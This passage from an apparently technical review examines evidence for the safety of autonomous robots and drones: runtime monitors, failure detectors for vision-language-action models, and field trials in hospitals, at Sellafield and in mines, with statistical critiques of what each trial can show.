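In the third, an attacker sent false ROS messages that pulled a drone off its mapping route. The security monitor reportedly detected the attack immediately. Another drone then used its camera to locate the affected one and guided it to a safe landing without satellite positioning.

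The security monitor works from *attack trees*, diagrams of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal. *SESAME* (Papoutsakis, Hatzivasilis and colleagues, 2025) builds these trees from public catalogues of known weaknesses and attacks, so the monitor may not recognise an attack that nobody has catalogued. Intrusion detection software supplies alerts, which the monitor uses to track an attack's progress through the tree. The monitor should respond well before the attack reaches the top of the tree, because by then the attacker has achieved the goal.

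### Flying on with a failing battery

The availability result is the easiest to misread, because availability measures how much of the time the drone is ready to work, not whether it hurts anyone. A drone can improve its availability by ignoring every warning until it crashes. In the battery scenario, the drone without SESAME lost time because it took the cautious action.

If the estimate of 0.9 was correct, nine out of ten drones in the same condition would have failed by the end of the mission. A failing drone might fall on the survivors it was looking for, or on their rescuers. An emergency landing at that point is also a poor backup, because it needs power from the battery, which is the part most likely to fail. Waiting until the failure probability is this high is the same mistake as waiting to switch until a robot reaches the boundary.

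The threshold of 0.9 is very hard to defend when two other drones are available to take over the area. Suppose turning back does harm D, a crash does harm C, and flying on raises the chance of a crash by p. Continuing is worthwhile only if pC is less than D, so a limit of 0.9 makes sense only if a crash is about 1.1 times as bad as turning back. If a crash were 100 times as bad, the limit should be 0.01. The best limit is not obvious, because a delay in a search can lead to deaths.

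The availability figures are unclear because Nikolaou and colleagues give no formula for them. A 510-second mission followed by a 60-second battery change would give about 89% availability, so the 80% figure presumably includes other delays, such as flights to and from the base.

The researchers do not report the detector's accuracy before the descent, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also do not report how many images they used or how many showed people, so a high accuracy could hide missed people, as with the detector for fallen patients. The uncertainty of 75% cannot mean a 75% chance of error, since the detector was almost always right. A 90% limit on uncertainty is arbitrary until someone relates the uncertainty scale to actual mistakes.

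Each result comes from one reported scenario, so these demonstrations show that the parts can work together but not how often they do. After one success in one trial, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for any monitor. They could have measured one by flying the drones for many hours with healthy batteries, familiar images and no attacker, and counting the interventions.

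### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

Robots that run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) are harder to monitor. A VLA is a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. A robot using one might respond to "put the cup on the tray" without separate programs for finding cups or planning a path. This leaves engineers few internal steps to check, so researchers look for signs of trouble in the network's activity or in its planned movements.

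*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two warning signs. The first is a pattern in the network's last layer that is unusual compared with the patterns from training. The second is inconsistency between successive plans. The network plans several movements ahead but carries out only the first few before planning again, so the plans overlap. If they keep disagreeing, the robot is probably in difficulty. An alarm sounds when either sign passes its limit.

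The researchers tested the method on six tasks with real robots, with about 80 attempts per task for each model. The score is the average *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) over all levels of *recall* (the share of failures that the method catches), and 1 is perfect. With a model called X-VLA, the combined detector scored 1.00 on a kitchen task and 0.86 on a task with blocks. With another model, π0.5, it scored 0.81 on the blocks task and 0.63 on a task with cups. A hospital buying a robot could not rely on a score from a different model or task. Because the score covers every possible alarm limit, it also does not give the share of failures missed at the limit the robot would use.

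Some other detectors require the network to generate 32 alternative plans at each step, which they then compare. This was too slow to run live in these tests, so the researchers applied those detectors to recordings afterwards. VLA-FAIL uses plans that the robot has already made and adds little delay.

An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent damage. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the onset of failure as the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that it needs help. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used a language model to mark such a moment in simulated attempts, then compared it with the timing of alarms. SAFE-MLP, an established detector, raised its alarms after the onset, on average, in three of four settings. In the worst reported example, the delay was 27%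 of the length of the attempt, which would be more than 5 seconds in a 20-second attempt.

Average detection times can make a monitor look better than it is. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses a common definition that averages only over the failures the monitor catches. A detector that catches a few early failures and misses all the others would therefore look fast, so any report of the average also needs to give the number of missed failures.

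Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) asked in *RESCUE* whether the alarms are worth acting on. They ran simulated robot arms through 1,562 attempts, saved the complete state every few steps, and made 128,340 restarts from the saved states. In some restarts the robot simply continued, while in others it first followed a fixed recovery routine of pausing, sometimes putting down what it was holding, and drawing back.

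In one set of 66 failures, 14 had a saved moment at which the robot still had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding by continuing. Adding the recovery routine as an option raised that number to 34. In the other 32, neither continuing nor the recovery routine reached 50% at any saved moment, so a better detector could not have rescued them without a better backup.

The researchers also calculated how many false alarms a detector could afford if each alarm made the robot stop, reset and start again. Suppose a fraction p of attempts fail, the detector catches a fraction d of those, and each catch saves an amount s. If it wrongly interrupts a fraction f of the successful attempts, at a cost c each time, acting on the alarms pays only if

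f < p/(1 − p) × ds/c

For example, if one attempt in ten fails, a perfect detector saves one minute per failure, and each needless reset takes five minutes, then the share of successful attempts that trigger a false alarm, f, must be below 2.2% for the detector to save time. In the conditions that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested, even a detector that caught every failure immediately would save time only if it raised false alarms on fewer than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. Researchers often set their detectors to a false alarm rate of 5%. One monitor tuned to that rate made each completed task take longer than it would have with no monitor.

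This calculation includes time and resets but not injuries. If each detected failure in the example prevented harm equivalent to 50 minutes, the limit on f would be above 100%, and acting on every alarm would be worthwhile. A robot that hands hot drinks to patients may therefore need the monitor even if it stops too often, though a robot that stacks blocks in an empty room may be better off without it.

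### The price of an alarm

When dangerous encounters are rare, most of a monitor's stops can be false alarms even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose the delivery robot passes 500 people a day, and one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous encounters and wrongly stops the robot in 1% of the others causes about five needless stops a day and one justified stop every 20 days, so only about one stop in 100 is justified.

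Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several readings in a row, but this leaves the backup less time to act. At 1.2 metres per second, a wait of half a second adds 60 centimetres to the stopping distance. The monitoring software also adds a delay. In tests with very short computing tasks, Paltrinieri and Ferrando found that their monitor typically made a run 6.5 times as long. The added time per task was usually about 5 to 17 milliseconds, in which the delivery robot moves about 2 centimetres at most. The delay could still matter for a robot that exchanges many messages a second, because each message must wait for the monitor to check it. They ran one task at a time, so they did not measure how long the queue becomes when many are active.

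A monitor that uses the same sensors as the robot's control system, as in the Safe-ROS prototype, has a more serious weakness. Checking the data may not help, because a scan that misses a patient's arm looks like a valid reading of an empty corridor. A bumper switch or a second scanner near the floor would add more protection than a more sophisticated monitor using the same data.

The backup action can also be unsuitable for the location. At a light show in Melbourne in July 2023, as many as 440 of 500 drones attempted emergency landings in the Yarra River after a technical fault, and almost 350 were lost in the water, according to *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. Nobody was hurt, and a river may well be a better place for falling drones than a crowded bank. But landing straight down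 is a reasonable default over a field, not over a motorway. Designers therefore need several backups and a rule for choosing between them by location, which makes the trusted part of the system more complex and harder to verify.

People may also switch the monitor off. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other. Uber's software also delayed emergency braking for one second after detecting a danger, because the developers worried about false alarms.

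Hospital staff face the same temptation on a smaller scale. A nurse with a late delivery may well override the monitor if it has already stopped the robot needlessly several times that day. The hospital could require a supervisor's key to disable the monitor and have the robot record every override. Engineers could then tell from a rise in overrides, before anyone was hurt, that staff had stopped trusting the alarms.

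## Trials in hospitals

Only a trial with real staff and patients can show how often nurses override a robot, or what happens when it meets a team moving a bed at the lift. How much it reveals depends on the ward the organisers choose and what they count. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that few assistive robots meant for hospitals have had long field tests.

### Delivery robots on working wards

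Warmbein and Sehn (2025) studied one delivery robot, JEEVES, in a nuclear medicine ward in Munich as part of a seven-month project. JEEVES began as a moving minibar for hotels and has four refrigerated drawers. Patients ordered water, towels, cool packs or toothbrushes through a phone app, and the robot brought them along the corridor.

The ward was about as easy a setting for a robot as a hospital can offer. Patients were in stable health and stayed isolated in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment. The ward had few visitors and very few emergency transports. The robot worked in a single corridor with nine rooms, because fire doors blocked the way to the other corridor. The manufacturer's operators were on the ward whenever the robot was, and in the last month they intervened only in emergencies.

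The robot had no direct effect on how far nurses walked, how stressed they felt or how much radiation they received. Warmbein and Sehn do not report how many collisions or near misses occurred, or how often operators intervened, for example by moving a chair out of the robot's way. The operators were well placed to count these events. The robot was also lightly used, with patients making 657 requests through the app in about six months. A quarter of these were for care that the robot could not give.

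Before the trial, Ohneberg and Stöbich (2025) interviewed 12 nursing staff at two German hospitals for the same project. The staff mentioned obstacles in corridors, doors that do not open automatically, and the danger of someone falling over the robot. They also thought the robot was poorly suited to intensive care and emergency departments. A quiet ward was a reasonable choice for a first trial, but results from it are weak evidence about how the robot would perform where staff expected problems.

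A hospital in Qingdao, China, uses delivery robots on a much larger scale. Its pharmacy prepares about 3,500 infusion bags a day for 40 wards, and the robots use the lifts and open doors by themselves. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a three-month period before the robots arrived with one afterwards. Delivery time for the same quantity of infusions fell from 103 minutes to 70, and the same seven logistics staff served twice as many wards.

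The robots ran "without incident" during those three months. Xu and colleagues do not define "incident" in their methods, and they report this result alongside paper jams and other equipment faults, so it probably means that no robot broke down rather than that nobody was hit. These robots can carry 300 kilograms at 2 metres per second. At that speed the load alone has 600 joules of kinetic energy, more than eight times as much as a 100-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1.2 metres per second.

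The fall in delivery errors is also hard to attribute to the robots, because the hospital introduced a labelling machine and new packaging software at the same time. The size of the fall is uncertain too, because the error rate drops from 0.033% to 0.0073% in the abstract, but the figures in the results table are ten times higher.

Moxi, the robot that often got lost in a Seattle-area hospital, had reportedly made more than 1.25 million deliveries in over 25 hospitals by 2025, according to *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* (2026). The review also describes a Mayo Clinic pilot in which a robot carried specimens between two areas and completed every task without a human escort, but it cautions that the published evidence is sparse and often comes from pilots or vendors. Moxi's delivery total measures use, and is evidence of safety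 only if the company also reports how often the robot hit someone or needed rescue.

### Disinfection robots and the bed mover

The ultraviolet light that kills microbes can also injure eyes and skin, so a disinfection robot can harm someone without touching them. University Hospital Zurich uses its robot in rooms after patients have been discharged, where the main remaining hazard is somebody walking in. The robot takes about 15 minutes per room and replaces the second of two cleaning passes. Its light does not reach inside closed cabinets or under beds, so the cleaners have to cover those places in the first pass.

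SESAME, the project that tested monitors on three drones, also had a healthcare pilot. CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, the EU's list of the project's results, includes a published safety and security analysis of an ultraviolet disinfection robot. The public evidence listed there for the pilot consists of analysis and tools, with no report of a ward trial or other record of a robot working among patients.

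Another EU-funded project, AVRICS, developed Violet, a disinfection robot for occupied rooms, according to CORDIS. Proving safety is harder for its developers than for the Zurich hospital, because the light must stay safe for a patient who cannot leave the room.

The two-robot bed mover came from SafeCOP, a European project that ran from 2016 to 2019. *Safe Cooperating Cyber-Physical Systems using Wireless Communication*, by Pop, Scholle and colleagues, describes two robots that would wheel an ordinary hospital bed between them through crowded corridors. The robots need a reliable wireless link to keep themselves and the bed from hitting anything. If the front robot stops but the rear one misses the message and pushes for another half second at 0.8 metres per second, its end of the bed moves 40 centimetres, which could swing the bed into a wall or a visitor.

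SafeCOP's remedy was a monitor that would disable the cooperation when it detected abnormal behaviour. The bed would then be stuck in the corridor, possibly with a patient in it. The planned safety case also had to cover outside emergencies. Pop and colleagues described the bed mover before it was built, so their paper documents a design but provides no evidence of safe use on a ward.

Some robots do not perform their intended task when they are tried in hospitals. *HoLLiECares* describes a robot for escorting patients that its developers tested in two German clinics. In the first test, they steered it by remote control. In the second, hardware and integration problems kept them from running the full escort function, although the robot's path planner had worked in simulation.

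Other recent tests involved no real patients. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care* (2026), participants played the nurse and the patient while a robot delivered drinks. *Development of smart patient care robot with enhanced autonomous navigation* (2026) used a model ward in which nobody moved. The paper argues that such a robot would work mainly at quiet times such as the night, when the few people around walk slowly enough to be treated as fixed obstacles. The assumption that everyone walks slowly fails when a nurse runs to a cardiac arrest.

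### Drones between hospitals

Drones began carrying urgent blood samples between Guy's Hospital and St Thomas' Hospital in central London in November 2024 (Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust, *NHS delivery drones take flight offering faster and greener patient care*, 2024). Wing, a drone company, flies them from roof to roof, and Apian, a healthcare logistics company, manages the service. A porter brings the package to the roof, and a certified pilot oversees each flight (Nagle, *Unlocking advanced BVLOS operations to improve patient care in London*, 2025). The drone flies at about 70 metres and up to 100 kilometres per hour, and lowers the package on arrival. The trip takes about two minutes, compared with 30 or more by road.

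The trial needed a change to the use of the airspace and an operational authorisation, which is the type of approval that SORA supports. Apian's *ACP-2023-061 Interim Trial report* describes a Temporary Reserved Area, which other aircraft can ask to enter. British drone trials have often closed the airspace to everyone else, which NATS's *Drones soar through London delivering NHS blood* (2024) calls impractical for routine deliveries. Apian planned at most ten deliveries a day, and the regulator was to review the trial after one, three and five months. The Civil Aviation Authority (2025) later extended the trial by six months and raised the limit to 40 flights a day.

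Apian reports no safety incidents, but the public version of its interim report leaves the number of flights blank and gives no figure for aborted flights. Nagle, who works for Wing, says the drones carried more than 5,000 patient samples in about six months, but one flight can carry several samples. Six months has about 130 weekdays, so the original limit of ten flights a day would allow at most 1,300 flights, or about 87 hours in the air at four minutes per round trip.

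There is less evidence on sharing the airspace. No crewed aircraft asked to enter the reserved area, so the procedure for letting one in went unused. Drone operators made two requests, and both succeeded. Apian concludes that the agreed safeguards were effective, but the unused procedure could have unnoticed faults. The next route may be a better test. UK Drone Map's *EGTR185 — London Health Bridge South West Hub* (2026) reproduces an official notice that reserved airspace around St George's Hospital for Apian from February to August 2026.

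In a Northumberland study, researchers sent ten units of red blood cells on a 68-kilometre journey by drone and, for comparison, ten by road, according to AABB's *Drones Complete UK's First 'Beyond Visual Line of Sight' Blood Delivery* (2024). The Engineer's *Blood packs successfully delivered in NHSBT drone trial* reports five journeys by each method. The drone flights did not reduce the blood's quality or shelf life. AABB calls drones a safe mode of transport on this basis, but the study tested only the blood and did not assess the safety of people under the route.

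Unmanned Airspace reported that the operator Skylift flew several drones at once across the Solent, off England's south coast, for a medical logistics project in June and July 2025. Skylift used a Temporary Danger Area and coordinated with the coastguard, police and air ambulance.

SAFIR-Med, a European project with its control centre in Antwerp, planned flights between hospitals and laboratories, a defibrillator delivery and a passenger drone flight for a doctor. Willmer (2022), in *Emergency-response drones to save lives in the digital skies*, reports that by July 2022 the team had completed simulations, a test of its system for avoiding other aircraft, and flights at test sites, but had not begun the live demonstrations. Helicus, the Belgian operator, said the choice of scenarios would depend on which authorisations it received. Willmer does not say how many flights were completed or aborted.

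In Milan, San Raffaele hospital designed and tested drone services for carrying biomedical material and for security, as part of the Flying Forward 2020 project. De Silvestri worked on the project for the hospital, and Capasso for a consultancy that helps operators obtain authorisation in Europe's "specific" category. The project therefore had regulatory expertise, but without a flight count there is no way to estimate how often the drones failed.

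### Automated infusions and triage

Autonomy in a hospital can also extend to treatment. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project on infusion pumps in intensive care, which studied the clinical system around the pump more than the pump itself. The researchers wrote four scenarios with different levels of autonomy and used them to ask people about risk, handover of control between clinician and pump, and accident investigation.

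One of its three methods was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts list the functions in a piece of work, such as prescribing, preparing and giving a drug, and record what each function needs before it can start. They then trace how ordinary variation in one function affects the others. In another method, analysts divide a task into steps and identify the mistakes a person could make at each. The third was SMART, an approach from NHS Digital, which was then the English health service's technology body.

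FRAM suits intensive care because the written procedure covers only part of what staff do. A FRAM model can include both the official prescribing route and the emergency route that Habli and colleagues describe, in which the doctor writes the prescription later.

The project's six recommendations indicate what patients, staff and regulators would need from a safety case:

- For patients, developers should consider the experience of treatment and the relationship with the clinician. A patient's relative who took part called concern about autonomous devices natural, but saw a "real and vital need" for them.
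- Staff need training that preserves their clinical skills and explains the limits of AI, and hospitals should consider creating specialist AI roles. The pump's design should help staff follow what it is doing and take over. For example, a nurse starting a shift should be able to see that the pump raised a dose an hour ago, and why.
- Regulators should promote existing good practice and set up a single framework for governing the safety of AI in healthcare.

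The researchers also want hazard analysis to cover the whole course of treatment. A pump could deliver the programmed dose and still harm a patient whose prescription changed while the nurse was away.

DAISY is a proof-of-concept triage system for emergency departments. Farrell and colleagues explain that it applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs, demographic details, symptoms and the part of the body affected. It then suggests possible diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals, but a clinician makes the final decision. Clinicians can inspect the rules, so a wrong suggestion is easier to trace than one from a neural network.

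Clinicians are a useful safeguard only if DAISY's suggestions do not weaken their judgement. Suppose DAISY omits the correct diagnosis from its list for 2% of patients. If clinicians notice nine out of ten omissions, the error remains for 0.2% of patients. If a crowded department makes them rely on the list and they notice only half, it remains for 1%. A trial could measure this effect by giving the same cases to clinicians with and without DAISY, including some cases where its list is wrong.

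### Hazards that appear on the ward

Lifts put robots and people in the same small space. The robot in *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* (2025) announces a request to ride alone, but nothing stops people from getting in. If they push the robot, it can get stuck and need rescue. *Human-facility interaction improving people's understanding of service robots and elevators* (2025) describes a system that lets the passenger board first and the robot follow, while everyone else stays clear. This order reduces the risk of a collision in the doorway, but it could leave the robot between a wheelchair user and the way out. The Munich trial could not reveal either problem because its robot never used a lift.

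Infection control adds work to robot deliveries. The nursing staff Ohneberg and Stöbich interviewed wanted robots cleaned after contact with patients. *Evaluation of disinfection methods for autonomous mobile robots used in hospital logistics* (Kardas, Bielec and colleagues, 2025) examined how to do this in emergency departments. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) assumes that cleaning a robot after it carries specimens or instruments takes two minutes of staff time and seven minutes at a cleaning station. It models a hospital with 360 transport requests a day, about half of them for specimens or instruments. If robots carried all of these roughly 180 loads, cleaning would take about six hours of staff time a day. Engineers should also check that repeated disinfection does not cloud the robot's laser scanner window.

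Robots also need people to load and unload them on every delivery. Siwek and Świetlicka simulated this with 33,079 real transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg. Their dispatch software predicted how long staff would be busy and chose robots when this reduced delays. But a robot looks most useful when porters are busy, so 46% of robot journeys began when no porter was free to load the robot, compared with 18% when the software assigned the same number of robot journeys at random.

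These calls compete with medical alarms and other interruptions, which earlier research has linked to medication errors. A rule that used a robot only when staff were free halved the number of calls and reduced delays, mostly by using robots less. Human porters still had the lowest average delay. This result assumes particular robot speeds and handling times, and a hospital where porters spend only about a fifth of their time on deliveries. A hospital with too few porters might benefit more from robots.

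Staff also find ways round a robot that disrupts their work. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies, found several in which robots increased workload and errors. One employee said, "If I want something done, I will do it myself". In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, a staff member described relatives trying to drive a robot while staff were in the way, and thought it better to keep it stationary. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* summarises a study of one hospital where staff on an acute medical ward barely tolerated a delivery robot because it interrupted them, while staff on an obstetrics unit responded differently.

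Workarounds can make a trial look safer than it is. If staff stop using a robot, it has no collisions, so a trial report should give the number of completed journeys each week as well as the number of accidents. Workarounds can also create hazards, such as when a nurse props open a fire door to let the robot through.

The harm from a stopped delivery depends on what the robot was carrying. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* reviews a hospital study in which the TUG robot did not carry medicines for immediate use or controlled drugs. This limit was sensible because faults with the power supply and carts sometimes put the robots out of service. The Qingdao hospital sends staff to deliver infusions by hand if a robot breaks down, leaves its route or cannot use a lift. In London, the drones fly only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., so the hospitals need a road service anyway. Losing a blood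 sample in a crash would be worse than delivering it late, because the patient would have to give blood again.

### Comparison groups and rare harm

The strongest controlled study of a ground robot is a randomised trial in Shanghai and Wuhan. Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate*, tested a mobile robot on 72 patients in isolation after treatment with radioactive iodine. Both the robot and conventional instruments measured each patient's temperature, blood pressure and radiation, in random order. The researchers recorded no adverse events, which they had defined in advance to include the robot colliding with a patient or moving off before finishing a measurement.

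The trial was better designed to test the measurements than the robot's movement. The researchers excluded people over 65 and anyone with poor eyesight, hearing loss, cognitive impairment or heart disease, who may be among the patients most at risk around a moving robot. They also report no significant difference between the two sets of readings, although their P values of 0.0001, 0.0438 and 0.0227 are all below their threshold of 0.05. The average difference in temperature was only about 0.1 °C, so it may be real but too small to matter.

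A trial's comparison can also fail to test whether the robot is safe. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* describes a care-home study with alternating phases. The researchers compared safety ratings between two phases that both included the robot, so the ratings cannot show whether it added any risk. They recorded no adverse events, although the median staff rating for collisions was 3 in the short-stay unit and 1 in the general care unit. If these ratings reflect actual collisions, "no adverse events" may mean only that nobody was hurt.

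Most of these trials can establish little about rare harm. The table gives the lowest 95% upper bound on the risk of harm per journey that each trial could support, on the generous assumption that every journey ended without harm. The bounds are calculated as 3/n, or with the exact version for small numbers.

| Trial | Most harm-free experience it could provide | Harm rate that remains possible |
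|---|---|---|
| Northumberland blood flights | 5 flights | 45% of flights |
| Li and colleagues' measuring robot | 72 patients | 4% of patients |
| Munich delivery robot | About 490 deliveries | 0.6% of deliveries |
| London drones, at ten flights a day for six months | 87 flight hours | One incident every 29 hours |
| Moxi in American hospitals | 1.25 million deliveries | One in about 420,000 deliveries |

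The more than 500,000 commercial deliveries Wing has made elsewhere are useful evidence about the aircraft, but less useful for judging a route between two hospital roofs in central London. The Moxi total is large enough to provide some evidence about fairly rare injuries, but only if the hospitals recorded every injury and the software stayed much the same.

A hospital could get better evidence by introducing robots one ward at a time, in random order, and counting collisions by robots and by porters. Suppose porters bump into someone once in 1,000 trips and robots half as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 47,000 trips by each. At Freiburg's 360 requests a day, that many trips would take almost nine months, or longer if some wards were much more crowded than others. Broken bones are far rarer than bumps,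 so comparing how often robots and porters cause them would require many hospitals to pool their records and agree on what counts as a collision.

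## Trials in nuclear sites, mines and other infrastructure

Nuclear stores and mine tunnels have few of the visitors, frail patients and busy nurses that complicate hospital trials. Managers control who enters, and the workers have training and protective equipment. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, argue that these conditions help engineers build a safety case. A nuclear accident may have worse consequences than a road accident, but a robot's surroundings at a nuclear site are much better controlled than those on a road.

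These sites are harder on robots. Radiation can damage electronics, so *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* advises developers to check the materials in a robot's casing and internal parts. Hydrogen can collect above a spent fuel pond, and methane in a coal mine, and a spark from a motor could ignite either. Satellite signals do not reach robots underground or underwater. A robot that breaks down may stop where nobody can safely fetch it. It could also damage the plant, for example by cracking a pipe that carries contaminated water.

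### Robots and drones at Sellafield

Sellafield, in north-west England, stores nuclear waste and is dismantling old reactors. In March 2018 an operator drove a robot called MIRRAX through part of a fuel reprocessing plant there that had stayed sealed for years. The robot mapped the area so engineers could plan how to dismantle it. According to *MIRRAX* (2022), this was the first mobile robot to enter the facility, and a cable supplied its power and communications.

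Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, followed with a three-day trial in 2021 and a first deployment in a highly radioactive "C5" area in 2023/24, according to Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?*. Sellafield Ltd's *Robotics in the Spot-light* describes Spot's first shift among radioactive material, when it wore a suit to keep contamination off. In 2025 operators controlled it from a science park in Whitehaven, outside the site, according to Sellafield Ltd. The company now plans to use these robots routinely. Its timeline doesn't include total hours, missions or breakdowns, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

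Some trials avoided real contamination. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes the robot Spot swabbing a simulated spill while its arm copied an operator's hand movements. This was a sensible way to test the arm, but it could not show how much work it takes to clean a contaminated robot. *RrOBO* reports that another team operated a robotic arm inside a contaminated glovebox, a sealed container in which workers handle dangerous material through built-in gloves.

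Industrial robots at Sellafield also use lasers to cut up empty waste containers. NDA's *How active demonstrators are challenging the norm at Sellafield*, from the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites, gives a rate of two containers a week. At that rate, the robots would repeat nearly the same task about 100 times a year. If a year passed without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate would be about 3% per container.

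People made most of the decisions in these deployments, so the deployments are better evidence for remote control than for autonomy.

### The argument for flying a drone inside a plant

In *Amanda Smith*, Donaldson interviewed the engineer who leads Sellafield's drone team. Before a flight inside a plant, the team tells the plant's managers the worst outcome it expects, which is a drone stuck in the area with its lithium-ion battery. The managers compare this with the plant's safety case and then decide whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the standard test in British safety law.

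This argument avoids most of the difficulty of proving software reliable. If the plant can tolerate a failed drone on the floor, nobody has to show that the drone will stay in the air. But the argument works only if the team has correctly identified the worst outcome. A damaged battery can catch fire, and a falling drone might hit a fragile pipe. For indoor flights with a risk of collision, the team uses drones inside protective cages.

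The team flies drones only where this keeps people out of danger, such as at height or in high-radiation areas. At the time of the interview, a pilot had to keep the drone in view, even on a pre-programmed route.

Even a working drone can be impossible to remove, because its motors draw in air for cooling and the team usually cannot take them apart to check for contamination. Several drones stay permanently in the areas they entered, where they can carry out later inspections. Their batteries usually prove clean enough to remove, but changing a propeller may require someone to go in wearing an air-fed suit and three pairs of gloves. In one trial, the team tied fishing line to a tiny drone before lowering it through a 150-millimetre opening, so that they could pull it back if it failed.

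### Safety cases for a pond and a glovebox

A robot that can move under its own control needs a more detailed safety argument. Anderson and Dennis wrote an outline safety case for an imagined robot boat that surveys a pond where spent fuel is stored under more than 10 metres of water. Sellafield Ltd and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commented on it. The main hazard they consider is the boat colliding with the pond or its contents, which they assume would cause a radiation dose of less than 2 millisieverts (mSv). The British limit for a nuclear worker is 20 mSv a year.

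Anderson and Dennis offer two ways to control this hazard. The first is a ring of flexible whiskers around the boat. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts power to the propellers. Engineers can estimate how often such a simple device will fail, and Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that it could be used now.

The outline does not resolve a problem with the whiskers. A boat keeps drifting after its power is cut, so the whiskers must be longer than the distance it drifts. If the boat came to rest with a whisker pressed against the wall, the propellers would stay off. Without an override, the whiskers would have prevented a gentle bump but left operators unable to retrieve the boat.

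The second method lets the boat steer away from obstacles. A learned image classifier and an independent sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, both check for obstacles, and either can trigger an avoidance manoeuvre. Written rules, which a model checker can examine, select the manoeuvre. If the boat responds too slowly, a timer can trigger a complete stop. Anderson and Dennis do not consider a safety claim for the classifier feasible, so the claim depends on the independent sensor. In 2023 they judged that the software tools for this method were not mature enough. The later Safe-ROS prototype used a similar verified agent, but only to stop the robot.

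Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, applied the first two stages of SACE to a glovebox with two robot arms. The glovebox and arms were real, but the AI that would identify, cut and package radioactive samples was hypothetical. The sealed box made the analysis easier because the engineers could control the lighting, pressure and humidity. The possible harms were cuts and radiation exposure.

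Even in this small space, analysing the robot's decisions produced many outcomes. The engineers rated them by severity to separate the dangerous ones from those that were merely inconvenient. They also found that SACE gave no method for confirming that they had considered every relevant environmental condition, so they relied on peer review instead. A hospital corridor would have many more conditions to consider.

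### Bringing a mine drone home

ASUMI is a University of York project on mine drones that retrace their route and land after a failure. According to the university's *Assuring the Safety of UAVs for Mine Inspection (ASUMI)*, such a drone can hurt someone by hitting them or by failing in a place where a person has to retrieve it. Farrell and colleagues add that in the worst case it could cause a fire or an explosion.

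In *ASUMI*, Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues give the example of the drone losing its signal and having to fly back without a pilot. The engineers derived safety requirements for this return-home function from a hazard analysis.

They also carried out a *dependent failure analysis*, a search for any single cause that could disable two protections, or any failure in one part that could spread to another. Suppose ordinary navigation fails on one flight in 100, and the return-home function fails on one attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on one flight in 10,000. But if a fifth of the navigation failures come from dust that also disables the return-home function, the drone is lost on about one flight in 500. A rockfall could be worse, because it might both cut the radio link and block the route back.

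The evidence came from laboratory experiments with a small drone and from a simulator called Aloft, which models mines and obstacles, including people. The York engineers found it difficult to validate the function in simulation. Neither the experiments nor the simulator can establish how often the drone would return home in a working mine, where there is dust, dripping water and draughts from ventilation.

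Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) later developed SCALOFT, a method for testing a mine drone in a wide range of situations. It monitors each test for safety violations and gives every violation an identifier so engineers can trace it. It also calculates how much of the planned range of situations the tests covered.

*Safety Inspections and Gas Monitoring in Hazardous Mining Areas Shortly After Blasting* reports an autonomous flight in a real mine. The drone measured gas about 40 minutes after a blast, when sending a person could have been dangerous. It found its position by matching laser scans to a known map. This works well in an unchanged tunnel, but a blast moves rock, so the map is likely to be least accurate near the blast site, where inspection is most needed. The flight shows that a drone can do the task, but many more flights would be needed to establish its reliability.

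### Following a pipe underwater

An underwater vehicle cannot retrace its route as easily, because currents push it sideways and it receives position information slowly. Farrell and colleagues describe a pipe-following vehicle whose neural networks label images formed from sonar echoes. The vehicle comes from a programme on assured autonomy run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

The engineers organised their safety argument with *bow-tie diagrams* and GSN. A bow-tie diagram has a dangerous event in the middle, such as the vehicle coming too close to an obstacle. Its causes are on the left and its consequences on the right, with the barriers that could interrupt each path in between. A strong current might be one cause, with a speed limit as a barrier. Engineers can then use GSN to connect the claim that each barrier works to the evidence for it.

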